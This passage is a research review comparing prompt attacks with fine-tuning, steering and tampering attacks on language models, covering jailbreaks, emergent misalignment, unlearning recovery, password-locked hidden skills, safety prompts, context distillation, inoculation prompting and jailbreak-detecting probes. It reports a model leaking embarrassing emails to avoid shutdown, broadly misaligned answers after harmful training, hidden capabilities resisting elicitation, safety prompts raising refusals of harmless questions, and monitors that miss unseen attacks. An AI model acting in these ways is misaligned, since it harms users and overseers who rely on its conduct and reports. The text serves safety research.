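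A lower share might just mean that the prompt looks less like an ordinary chat. Nuti and colleagues found that ordinary web text also has a much lower share than chats, so they checked whether the share was lower for jailbreaks that worked. The share separated successful jailbreaks from other prompts with scores of 0.83 to 0.94 in four models, but only 0.66 in Vicuna 13B and 0.51 in Llama 3 8B, which almost never complied. The other prompts included harmless requests and harmful requests without an optimised string, so part of the separation may come from the strings rather than from the jailbreaks' success.

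These results fit the view that a jailbreak makes a chat model run more like its pretrained version. But the pretrained model is only a rough stand-in for the compliant copy in the running example, which is still a chat model. The method also gives both models' layers the same states, which the jailbreak has already changed, whereas the distance ratio compares the prompted model with a copy that reads only the request. A jailbreak could therefore lower the fine-tuned share and still leave the states far from the copy's.

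Nuti and colleagues also showed Llama 2 7B many examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. With more examples, the chat model's final state became relatively closer to the pretrained model's, because the pretrained model had also begun to refuse. A distance ratio computed only at the last layer would have suggested that fine-tuning mattered less, even though the fine-tuned share of the computation across layers rose.

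### Broad misalignment from training and from examples

Harmful fine-tuning can change much more than a model's willingness to comply. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, measured on 168 questions outside the training subjects.

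Examples in a prompt can produce similar misalignment rates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of harmful advice and then asked it 64 questions, most of them about other things. Presenting the examples as an assistant's earlier answers, rather than as documents to consult, raised the misalignment rate by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 points for sports advice. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. On 35 questions unrelated to the subjects of the advice or to similar risks, the rate was 28.6% when the financial examples appeared as earlier answers and 1.1% when they appeared as documents.

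The harmful text was therefore not enough on its own, and the model also had to treat it as behaviour to continue. Fine-tuning always presents the training answers as the model's own, so the examples resemble fine-tuning more closely than the documents do. Presentation can also matter in fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a finding by Betley and others that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment, but the effect largely disappears when the same code is presented as material for a security course. But Nadaf's own fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 14B didn't show this difference in their answers.

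The similar rates are only weak evidence that prompting and fine-tuning produce equivalent outputs, since they come from different models and different questions. The effect of examples also depends much more on the model than the effect of fine-tuning does. Liu and colleagues found a gap of only 10.9 points for financial advice on Grok 4.1, and no gap on several other recent models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning caused broad misalignment in all four models tested, with each of three datasets, at rates from 16.67% to 35%. For some models, a short list of examples doesn't reproduce even the average behaviour of the fine-tune.

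### Do prompts and harmful training use the same directions?

Liu and colleagues measured only answers. Nadaf's experiments are more informative about internal states, because Nadaf used prompts to find directions in a model and then tested whether harmful training depends on those directions.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B read the same answer after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Any difference in the model's internal states as it read the answer therefore came from the system prompt. Nadaf used such differences to compute a four-dimensional subspace (all combinations of four directions) for each of four subjects. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces would overlap by only 0.0008.

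Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its states at every step. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding these directions to the original model's states, without any training, raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4%.

This is good evidence that prompts and harmful training use some of the same directions. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented broad misalignment by stopping the model from learning much from the data at all. The results of adding the subspace are separate evidence that the directions can cause misalignment, but they too come from a single model.

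A prompt could reproduce the fine-tune's shift along these directions perfectly and still have a poor distance ratio, because the subspace has only four dimensions and the model's states have 5,120. This happens in the example with distances of 8 and 10, where the prompt matches only the part that causes the behaviour.

Researchers can also compare the shifts by which features they change. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's states into features that people can try to label. Fine-tuning changed between 7% and 27% of the features, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Harmful training strengthened features for role-play, sarcasm and manipulation, along with features that normally respond to requests to bypass the model's restrictions. It weakened features for refusal and for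 the model's identity as an assistant.

In some respects, a harmfully fine-tuned model's internal states resemble those of an ordinary model that has just read a jailbreak or role-play prompt. Such a prompt should therefore bring the original model closer to the fine-tuned one in those respects. A direct comparison would be needed to show whether it changes the relevant features by the right amounts, and whether it changes many others as well.

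A prompt would also have to reproduce the fine-tune's internal shift on text unrelated to the harmful behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the original and fine-tuned models' states on the first few tokens of random text often differ in a way specific to the fine-tune. Adding this difference as a steering vector can make the model write text like the fine-tuning data. A prompt that changes the original model's states only when a relevant request arrives would not reproduce this shift.

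A shift that is much the same on all texts is easier to imitate than one that varies. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tests how much of a harmful fine-tune's effect is the same across texts. The experiment adds the average shift that fine-tuning causes on the training prompts to the original model's states on new prompts. This brought the states closer in direction to the fine-tuned model's in layer 32, with some exceptions in layer 64. The experiment is the closest published counterpart to the distance ratio for a harmful fine-tune, but it uses steering instead of a prompt.

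### More than one fine-tuned state

Fine-tuning on the same data can produce quite different internal states, so a prompted model may not have a single target to match. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on insecure or secure code. With LoRA, training on insecure code moved the model's states about 8 units towards a direction associated with a misaligned persona, compared with less than half a unit for secure code. The shift appeared with all five random seeds. Full fine-tuning on the same insecure code moved the states away from that direction.

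A prompt that makes the original adopt a misaligned persona would therefore bring it closer to a LoRA copy but might take it farther from a fully fine-tuned one. If the prompt and the fine-tune shift the model in opposite directions overall, c is negative and the distance ratio is above 1, however small the prompt's effect. Changing the training data may matter less than changing the training method. Nadaf compared models trained separately on different harmful data, all with LoRA, and found they shared a direction at 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a chance match.

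*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* also distinguishes a misaligned persona from a loss of alignment training. Broad misalignment went with movement towards the persona, not with a general drift back towards the base model. A jailbreak that makes a chat model run more like its pretrained version could therefore imitate a copy that has lost its safety training reasonably well, but not a copy with a harmful persona.

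## Whether fine-tuning attacks predict what prompt attacks can do

Suppose a company wants to know how much harm users could do with its chat model through prompts alone. Its testers try thousands of prompts, and the best one makes the model comply with 5% of harmful requests. That figure is a minimum, because a prompt they didn't try might do better. The testers could also fine-tune a copy of the model until it complies, which takes much less searching. If the copy complies with 60% of the requests, they might treat 60% as an estimate of what the untried prompts could do.

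Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) think that attacks on a model's weights or internal states, called *tampering attacks*, can help predict what prompt attacks can do. They take the idea from safety engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times heavier than any it will carry in use. Tampering attacks are the heavier load, and *input-space attacks*, which change only the text, are the ordinary one. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, they ran both kinds of attack on the same models and compared the results.

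### Suppressed knowledge under eleven attacks

Most of the experiments used *unlearning*, training that tries to remove some knowledge from a model and leave the rest. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to suppress biology knowledge with dangerous uses. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one released by other researchers, for a total of 65. They measured the suppressed knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

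Of the five input-space attacks, two used the model's gradients to choose tokens, one chose tokens by the probability the model assigned them, one used another language model to write and revise the text, and one was a prompt written by hand. Each attack had to produce a single text that worked on all the questions, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

Three of the six tampering attacks used fine-tuning. Two were "adversarial" and trained the model on biology papers, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. The third was "benign" and trained the model on Wikipedia text. A fourth attack deleted the least important 15% of the weights. The last two adjusted the vectors at the positions of a fixed instruction, one in the embeddings and the other in layer 5. The embedding attack is in effect a soft prompt, so "tampering" here includes a method that doesn't change the model's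 weights.

These are the accuracies for the best version from each method, meaning the one that forgot most of the dangerous knowledge for the least loss of general ability:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| RMU (disturbs states on dangerous text) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
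| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| RepNoise (pushes states towards noise) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| ELM (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting (sends states in unrelated directions) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR (trains against simulated fine-tuning) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PB&J (projects states away from the knowledge) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

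On average, the best text attack raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and the best tampering attack raised it by about 34. Someone who tested representation rerouting only with text attacks would conclude that it works almost perfectly. Only TAR held up against tampering, but it made the model so bad at writing that Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable.

As with the compliant copy of the chat model, the fine-tuning mostly undid a suppression rather than teaching the model the answers. Some runs used biology papers from the dangerous area, but others used only harmless ones. A single training step on 64 excerpts from harmless papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step can hardly teach that much, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

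### A ceiling for text attacks

Che and colleagues found that the better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks on each model did at least as well as the best input-space attack on 64 of the 65 models. They then repeated the comparison with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew about. Fine-tuning equalled or beat it on 60 of the 65. The most compute-intensive text search needed up to 25,600 passes through the model, while the fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 by the researchers' count.

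The evidence from these 65 models is closer to eight separate tests than to 65, because nearly all of them come from eight training runs. If the ceiling holds for one version of a model, it will probably hold for a version saved slightly later in the same run. All 65 also descend from one original model, which further weakens the evidence.

No theorem guarantees that fine-tuning attacks set an upper limit on prompt attacks either. The best possible prefix would give a true upper limit for typed text, but nobody knows how to find it. A short round of fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a limit, because one weight update generally can't reproduce a prompt's effect on every token. In the table above, the original model reached 0.75 with text but only 0.71 with tampering. This model had no suppressed knowledge to recover, which may be why fine-tuning helped so little.

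The ceiling that fine-tuning sets on prompt attacks looks weaker for refusals. Che and colleagues ran the same eleven types of attack on nine chat models based on Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. On the eight that refuse, fine-tuning was at least as harmful as the best of the five input-space attacks. They also tried Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs that uses only text. Tampering with the model did not tend to beat Cascade. So a ceiling that holds against five known attacks can fail against a better one, and the method is supposed to anticipate better attacks. Longer or better-tuned fine-tuning might have restored the ceiling.

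### Why three patterns explain most of the results

A ceiling alone isn't enough to compare how vulnerable two models are to text attacks. The comparison also requires success under tampering to rise and fall with success under text attacks. Che and colleagues looked for such relationships by arranging the results in a grid, with a row for each of the 65 models, a column for each attack, and the gain in accuracy in each cell. They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds a few patterns that can be combined to approximate the grid. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation.

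Part of the reason is that five of the eleven columns are nearly duplicates. They contain the results of the input-space attacks, which nearly always succeed on the same models and have correlations with one another from 0.78 to 0.97. If five attacks had equal variation and every pair had a correlation of 0.9, a single pattern would explain (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5, or 92%, of their variation.

The other part probably comes from the size of the gains. Che and colleagues describe subtracting each column's average and weighting the models by how well the unlearning had worked, but they do not mention putting the attacks on a common scale. Without that step, an attack whose gains have a standard deviation of 15 points contributes 25 times as much variance as one with a standard deviation of 3. Adversarial fine-tuning produced by far the largest gains, so the 89% may largely describe how fine-tuning results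 differ between models. That would fit their observation that the first pattern separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from all the others.

Adversarial fine-tuning also differs from the other attacks in the correlations. Its LoRA and full versions correlate less with each other than the input-space attacks do with the attack on layer 5. This is probably because fine-tuning brings almost every model back to a similar level. Excluding TAR, the methods in the table end up between 0.57 and 0.71 under tampering. The gain then depends mainly on how much knowledge the unlearning had hidden and on the details of the training run. The text attacks recover much less, so their success depends on how well the knowledge was hidden.

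Milder kinds of tampering were better predictors of whether text attacks would succeed. The success of pruning, benign fine-tuning and the two attacks on vectors correlated with the success of text attacks. The attack that sets the upper bound is therefore not the one to use for ranking models. In the table, representation rerouting lost 40 points under tampering, compared with 31 for RMU, but only 2 points under text attacks, compared with 8 for RMU.

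Che and colleagues also tested directly whether tampering attacks help predict the worst result that any input-space attack would produce. They fitted a regression on the models from seven unlearning methods and applied it to those from the eighth. With four attacks as predictors, the fit improved from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, when the four included tampering attacks. Tampering attacks didn't consistently help predict the result of the *average* text attack, because other text attacks already predict that well.

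The predictions didn't carry over well to other tests of the same subject. When Che and colleagues switched from WMDP-Bio to the UK AI Security Institute's biology evaluation and accounted for the overlap between the two, most tampering attacks predicted little. Pruning and benign fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

Three patterns explained 96% of the variation across the nine refusal models, but this is less impressive than it sounds because nine models can show at most eight independent patterns. Tampering did not clearly correlate with the five input-space attacks, although it did correlate with Cascade. With only nine models, either result could be due to chance.

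### A model that resists text but not steering

Mishra and colleagues, who warn against reading success under steering as a sign of weakness to prompts, have evidence for this beyond their theorems about internal states. They put 572 harmful requests to seven models, first without an attack, then with a simple text attack that makes the reply begin as if the model were complying, and then with steering. These are the shares of requests that the models didn't refuse:

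| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama 3 8B, adversarially trained | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

Other researchers trained the last model to keep refusing while an attacker disturbs its internal states. It refused every request under the text attack, but steering got past its refusals 91% of the time. A tester who saw only the steering results would think it nearly as weak as the ordinary Llama 3 8B.

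Mishra and colleagues tried only one simple text attack on the adversarially trained model, so the score of 0.000 is poor evidence that no text would work. Che and colleagues included a Llama 3 8B with this kind of training among their nine chat models, and report that all the safety-tuned models could be jailbroken and that fine-tuning and Cascade were the most effective attacks. Mishra and colleagues also count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and by that measure Qwen already complies with more than half of the requests when nobody attacks it.

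Developers of closed models face the same problem of interpretation. Mishra and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe answers in standard safety tests, but gave more when steering suppressed its awareness of being tested. In one trial, the misalignment rate was 8%. It is unclear from this rate alone whether the model would behave similarly outside a test, or whether the misalignment came from internal states that no conversation would ever produce.

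### How both papers can be right

Che and colleagues give evidence that the highest success rate any prompt could reach on a model is usually no higher than the success rate under tampering. Mishra and colleagues deny that a high success rate under tampering implies a high one for prompts. Both claims are compatible with a model on which tampering succeeds 90% of the time and the best possible prompt succeeds 2% of the time.

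Each paper's data also support the other's claim. In Mishra and colleagues' table, steering does at least as well as text attacks on six of the seven models, and on the seventh it falls short by about two requests out of 572. In Che and colleagues' table, representation rerouting gives results similar to those of the adversarially trained Llama, with accuracy of 0.28 under text attacks and 0.66 under tampering.

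Used as a ceiling on what text attacks can do, a tampering test is useful mainly when the result is low. If even fine-tuning can't make a model comply, text probably can't either. If fine-tuning succeeds, the danger from text could lie anywhere between the best attack found so far and the ceiling. Mishra and colleagues want benchmarks to report success by prompting and success by internal changes separately, which would show both ends of this range.

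We can't tell from a ceiling or a correlation whether the attacks share a mechanism. Suppose many kinds of small disturbance can stop some models from refusing. A prompt might do this by making the request look harmless, and steering might do it by pushing the state along the refusal direction. Both attacks would succeed on these models and fail on more robust ones, so their success rates would be correlated even though they do different things inside the model.

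In their main text, Che and colleagues take the three patterns as a sign that the attacks work through "related mechanisms", but in their appendices they attribute the weak correlations to tampering working through different mechanisms. The second explanation fits better with how adversarial fine-tuning differs from the other attacks. It also gives a better reason to run tampering tests, because an attack that worked just like a prompt would add little to a search over prompts.

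Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, found a link across prompts rather than across models. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples with a jailbreak prompt added to each request, then used the same prompt in testing. Jailbreaks that worked better on the untuned model also tended to work better after this training. They caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts that worked well alone. Some correlation is also expected because the prompt is still present when the tuned model is tested. Their results extend the evidence for a ceiling to closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and usefully a model complies, several strong prompt attacks stayed below 0.6, while the most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning reached 0.8 or more.

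### Skills hidden behind a password

For most models, s is unknown, so nobody can check how far t is from it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A prompt that restores the full skill is therefore known to exist, but a tester who doesn't know the password is very unlikely to find it.

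Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the whole skill without the password. It could also recover skills other than the one demonstrated, including some locked with a different password. Here a high t correctly predicts a high s, and a search over ordinary prompts could have missed the locked skills completely. This is the strongest support for the approach of Che and colleagues. But the prediction depends on there being a password, and a model with representation rerouting may have no text that works like one.

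*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used a method based on representation rerouting to make the hidden skills harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skills of both the models trained this way and the ordinary password-locked ones, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the models trained with the new method. So tampering with a model doesn't always recover more than prompting does, and a tester who used steering to estimate the upper limit of multiple-choice performance would have underestimated it.

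### When every model fails the tampering test

A ceiling can reassure a tester only if it is low, and hardly any models currently score low under tampering. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine tampering attacks, using the same 0-to-1 scale as Murphy and colleagues. For each model and attack, the researchers searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search can select a model that complies but has lost much of its knowledge. In one such case, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

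Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. One of the five had the same type of adversarial training as the model that resisted text attacks in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Larger models did no better in preliminary tests, where Llama 3 70B reached 0.93.

Scores under the worst attack are so high that they hardly distinguish between models. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering and its base version 0.31, but all the undefended models of this size ended up between 0.86 and 0.90 under their worst attack. (The base model's low starting score probably reflects how poorly it follows instructions, not caution.) These scores measure the danger from someone who has the weights, but they hardly narrow down how high someone limited to prompts could push the score.

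The milder attacks might be more informative, since benign fine-tuning was among the better predictors of text attacks in the unlearning experiments. Hossain and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version with one of the defences were equally harmful on average under malicious attacks, but after benign fine-tuning their average harmfulness was 0.35 and 0.26, respectively. None of the nine attacks uses a prompt alone, so these results can't show whether the defended version is also safer against text attacks. Running the input-space attacks on the same 21 models would test that, and would also show whether the ceiling holds for models other than Llama 3 8B.

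## What this means for safety defences that work at the prompt

When a company keeps its chat model's weights private, users can only send the model text. The company can also defend the model at the prompt, with a safety system prompt or a filter on what users send. A safety system prompt is an attempt to emulate fine-tuning, because it is meant to make the model behave as if it had received more safety training.

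### How a safety prompt changes the model

A safety system prompt needs only output equivalence. The prompted model should refuse what a better-trained model would refuse and answer the rest, whatever its internal states are. But the outputs have to match on any text a user might add, including text written to break the match.

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied how safety prompts affect the internal states of eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They put one of three safety prompts, or none, before 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions of similar form and length, and recorded the last layer's state at the final input token. The harmful and harmless questions mostly fell into separate regions even without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. Instead, the prompts moved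 both groups in similar directions, partly towards the region where the models refuse.

On this evidence, a safety prompt makes a model more willing to refuse but no better at recognising harm. Orca 2 complied with 54% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt and 2–3% with one. Llama 2 Chat complied with none of them, with or without a prompt, but the prompts raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to between 10% and 21%. The wording also mattered for some models. An early Mistral model complied with 65% of the harmful questions without a prompt, and with 20%, 31% or 55% depending on the prompt.

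The shift towards refusal is weak evidence that the prompt works the same way as safety training, because any prompt that causes refusals has to move the last layer's state at that token towards refusal. The states in earlier layers would be more informative.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a soft prompt to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. They started from Llama 2's official safety prompt, and the training lowered compliance on a standard set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%. An operator who can only write text can't use this method.

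### Safety prompts against trained safeguards

In Wolf and colleagues' Bayesian account, a safety prompt is evidence for good behaviour, and an attacker can outweigh it with more text. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) measured how well prompts hold up compared with safeguards that act on the weights or internal states.

They used Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic's models should behave, to generate about 18,000 conversations and stories that follow its principles. They trained a small LoRA correction on these texts and another on similar texts based on a handbook about careful work. Subtracting the second correction from the first removed much of what the two sets had in common, such as their style.

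They compared the result with a one-paragraph safety prompt, a 7,700-token prompt summarising the constitution, and steering along a refusal direction. The table shows the attack success rate on Qwen3.5 4B without a defence, in per cent, and how many percentage points each defence lowered it by. The LoRA figures are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | No defence | Safety prompt | Constitution prompt | Steering | LoRA |
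|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks (average of four) | 34.9 | 21.9 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 30.9 |
| Many random variants of a request | 76.1 | 60.5 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 63.1 |
| Requests revised by another model | 44.3 | 18.1 | 25.4 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Conversations of several turns (average of two) | 97.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 30.1 |

The prompts worked well against attacks that didn't adapt to the model's answers, but they did almost nothing in longer conversations. The LoRA correction worked better in those conversations, although about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. It also lowered accuracy on a coding test by about 21 points from 45.8%, compared with 1.4 points for the safety prompt, and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

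Lowet and Kurzeja then tested whether distance weakens system prompts by inserting passages from old books between the prompt and a jailbreak. The prompts' advantage shrank as the passages got longer, and eventually the prompted model resisted attacks less well than a model with the same passages and no prompt. Steering and the LoRA correction, which act at every token, kept working.

Attention dilution can explain why the prompts' advantage faded, but something else must have made the prompted model less safe than the unprompted one. The usual formula for a prompt's share of attention also doesn't apply to three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 4B, because those layers use linear attention without softmax. The overall results were similar, though smaller and more variable, in three other model families with up to 8 billion parameters.

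A prompt's content matters as well as its position. In another test, the model had access to a simulated email account and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. Without a defence, it did so in 39.3% of runs. The constitution prompt lowered this rate by 18.7 percentage points, while the safety prompt made no clear difference. The safety prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests, but in this test the model could leak information without being asked. The LoRA corrections trained on the constitution almost eliminated leaking, even though their training texts contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests.

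### Training the prompt into the weights

*Context distillation* trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. If p is the safety prompt, π₀ the original model and π_θ the model in training, a common version adjusts the weights θ to minimise

D(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | p ⊕ x))

averaged over requests x. Its success depends on output equivalence, but here the developer adjusts the weights to match the prompt. In *on-policy* distillation, the model in training writes the answers, and the developer compares its probabilities with those of the prompted original at each token. The training therefore corrects mistakes that the model actually makes.

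Once a safety prompt has been distilled into the model's weights, there is no prompt in the context for later text to dilute. In the Bayesian picture, distillation moves the prompt's effect from the evidence to the prior odds, but an attacker can still outweigh those odds with more text.

The distilled model could even be safer than the prompted one. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) generates varied safety prompts and places each right before a potentially harmful request, where a prompt should be strongest. A model that learned this behaviour and kept it in long conversations would outperform the prompt it learned from, but training only on short exchanges doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will last.

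*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) trains models on safety guidelines the models wrote themselves. The models kept much of the benefit after the guidelines were removed from the prompt, and they resisted two kinds of adaptive attack better than before. Some attacks still succeeded, and the models refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. More training made the models safer but eventually increased these false refusals.

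Distillation can also pass on a teacher's weaknesses. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained models on the safe answers of another model, o1-mini, not on the effect of a prompt. Jailbreaks got past o1-mini 3.1% of the time, and the paper warns that the teacher's small flaws may have become notable failures in the students. Training texts can weaken safety even when they contain nothing harmful. When Lowet and Kurzeja used only the correction trained on the careful-work handbook, the success rate of requests revised by another model rose from 44% to nearly 100%.

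Some published results on distilling "safety prompts" measure how well a model detects unsafe text, rather than how well it resists attacks. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the safety prompt tells the model how to judge whether statements from datasets such as collections of hate speech violate safety standards. A good score on this task doesn't show that the model would refuse a harmful request.

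A distilled model also needs testing with its old prompt, because an operator may leave the prompt in place. *When Context Returns* (2026) tests models with and without the prompt. To remove the prompt, it deletes the text but keeps the markers around it, so that a change of template can't account for the difference in results.

### Inoculation prompting

An input filter checks the user's text and blocks it if it looks like an attack. The filter relies on texts with the same effect on the model looking similar to the filter, not on two models matching. Experiments with *inoculation prompting* give reason to doubt that such texts do look similar.

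Fine-tuning data can teach an unwanted trait along with a wanted one. In inoculation prompting, the developer starts each training example with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt when the model is deployed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example came with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals, though not every time, and still answered in English. It learned Spanish but hardly ever used capitals when the instruction was to use capitals instead.

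The method also worked on emergent misalignment. A system prompt that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The effect depended on the prompt's meaning. For a model trained on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned the hidden errors worked, but a very similar one that left them out did not.

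Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the weights less. This fits the way training works, because each training step pushes up the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A prompt that raises p from 0.01 to 0.99 reduces this push from 0.99 to 0.01. If the prompted model's outputs already matched the training data exactly, there would on average be nothing left to learn. Inoculation should therefore work better the more closely the prompted model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Wichers and others, who found that prompts that elicited a trait more strongly before training also inoculated against it better.

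### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

Inoculation leaves the behaviour in the model, and some prompts can bring it back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied which prompts do this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five kinds of harmful advice, with the system prompt about a malicious assistant before every example. They then tried many other system prompts and measured how often the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

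The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original inoculation prompt. Less direct prompts about risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate. Some of the increase could come from the prompts alone, since a model without the fine-tuning may also behave badly when told to. But *Inoculation Adapters* found that its inoculation prompts often failed to produce misalignment in such models, possibly because the models refused.

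To predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's state at the last token before the answer and compared it with the average state over the training examples, which included the inoculation prompt. They also compared each prompt's text with the inoculation prompt, using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors according to their meaning. The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with how often the behaviour returned, both in this experiment and in a second one where the inoculated trait was writing in capitals.

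| Behaviour and model | Similar internal states | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Prompts that put the model in a state close to the one in training were much more likely to bring the behaviour back, even if they were worded differently. Kwon and colleagues cite an example from the earlier inoculation experiments in which a model showed misalignment when told that it writes *secure* code, a statement containing nothing that a text filter would block.

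The comparison is somewhat unfair to text filters. Some of the prompts in the second experiment told the model not to use capitals. A general measure of textual similarity may well rate these as close to the inoculation prompt because they are about the same subject. A filter trained on examples of working triggers would probably do better. The measure based on internal states also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the layer where its correlation was highest. They acknowledge that they found only a correlation, in one model family and for two behaviours, so the similar states may not cause the behaviour to return.

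A developer who knows the inoculation prompt could use the method to rank candidate prompts without generating any answers. The method wouldn't help with an unknown trigger, because there would be no reference state to compare with.

### Monitors that read internal states

A monitor that reads the model's internal states can catch an attack whose text looks harmless. This depends on the attack sharing feature directions with the examples used to train the monitor. A developer might train the monitor on fine-tuned or steered copies of the model, which are easy to make in large numbers, and hope that it detects prompted attacks too.

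A monitor trained on steered copies could learn the wrong feature. Suppose steering moves every state 10 units along a vector v, and the monitor raises an alarm above 5 units. It will separate steered from unsteered states perfectly. But if a jailbreak moves the states only 3 units along v and gets the rest of its effect in other ways, the monitor will miss it. Fine-tuned copies carry a similar risk, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces even on unrelated text, and the monitor could learn to detect those traces. Prompts and harmful training share some directions, which is a reason for some optimism, but a monitor won't necessarily detect them.

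Even monitors trained on prompted attacks often fail on other prompted attacks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes used the model's internal state at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. On attack methods included in training, their predictions were at least 70% accurate in all five models and over 80% accurate in three.

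The researchers then left one method out of the training and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and on some methods the probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, a model without explicit safety training, where the probes transferred better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. A badly placed threshold could also explain some of the failures. If a new attack raises the probe's scores for all its prompts, the probe may predict success for nearly all of them, even if the successful attempts still score higher.

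### How laboratories combine text classifiers and probes

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked only text, with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. They raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

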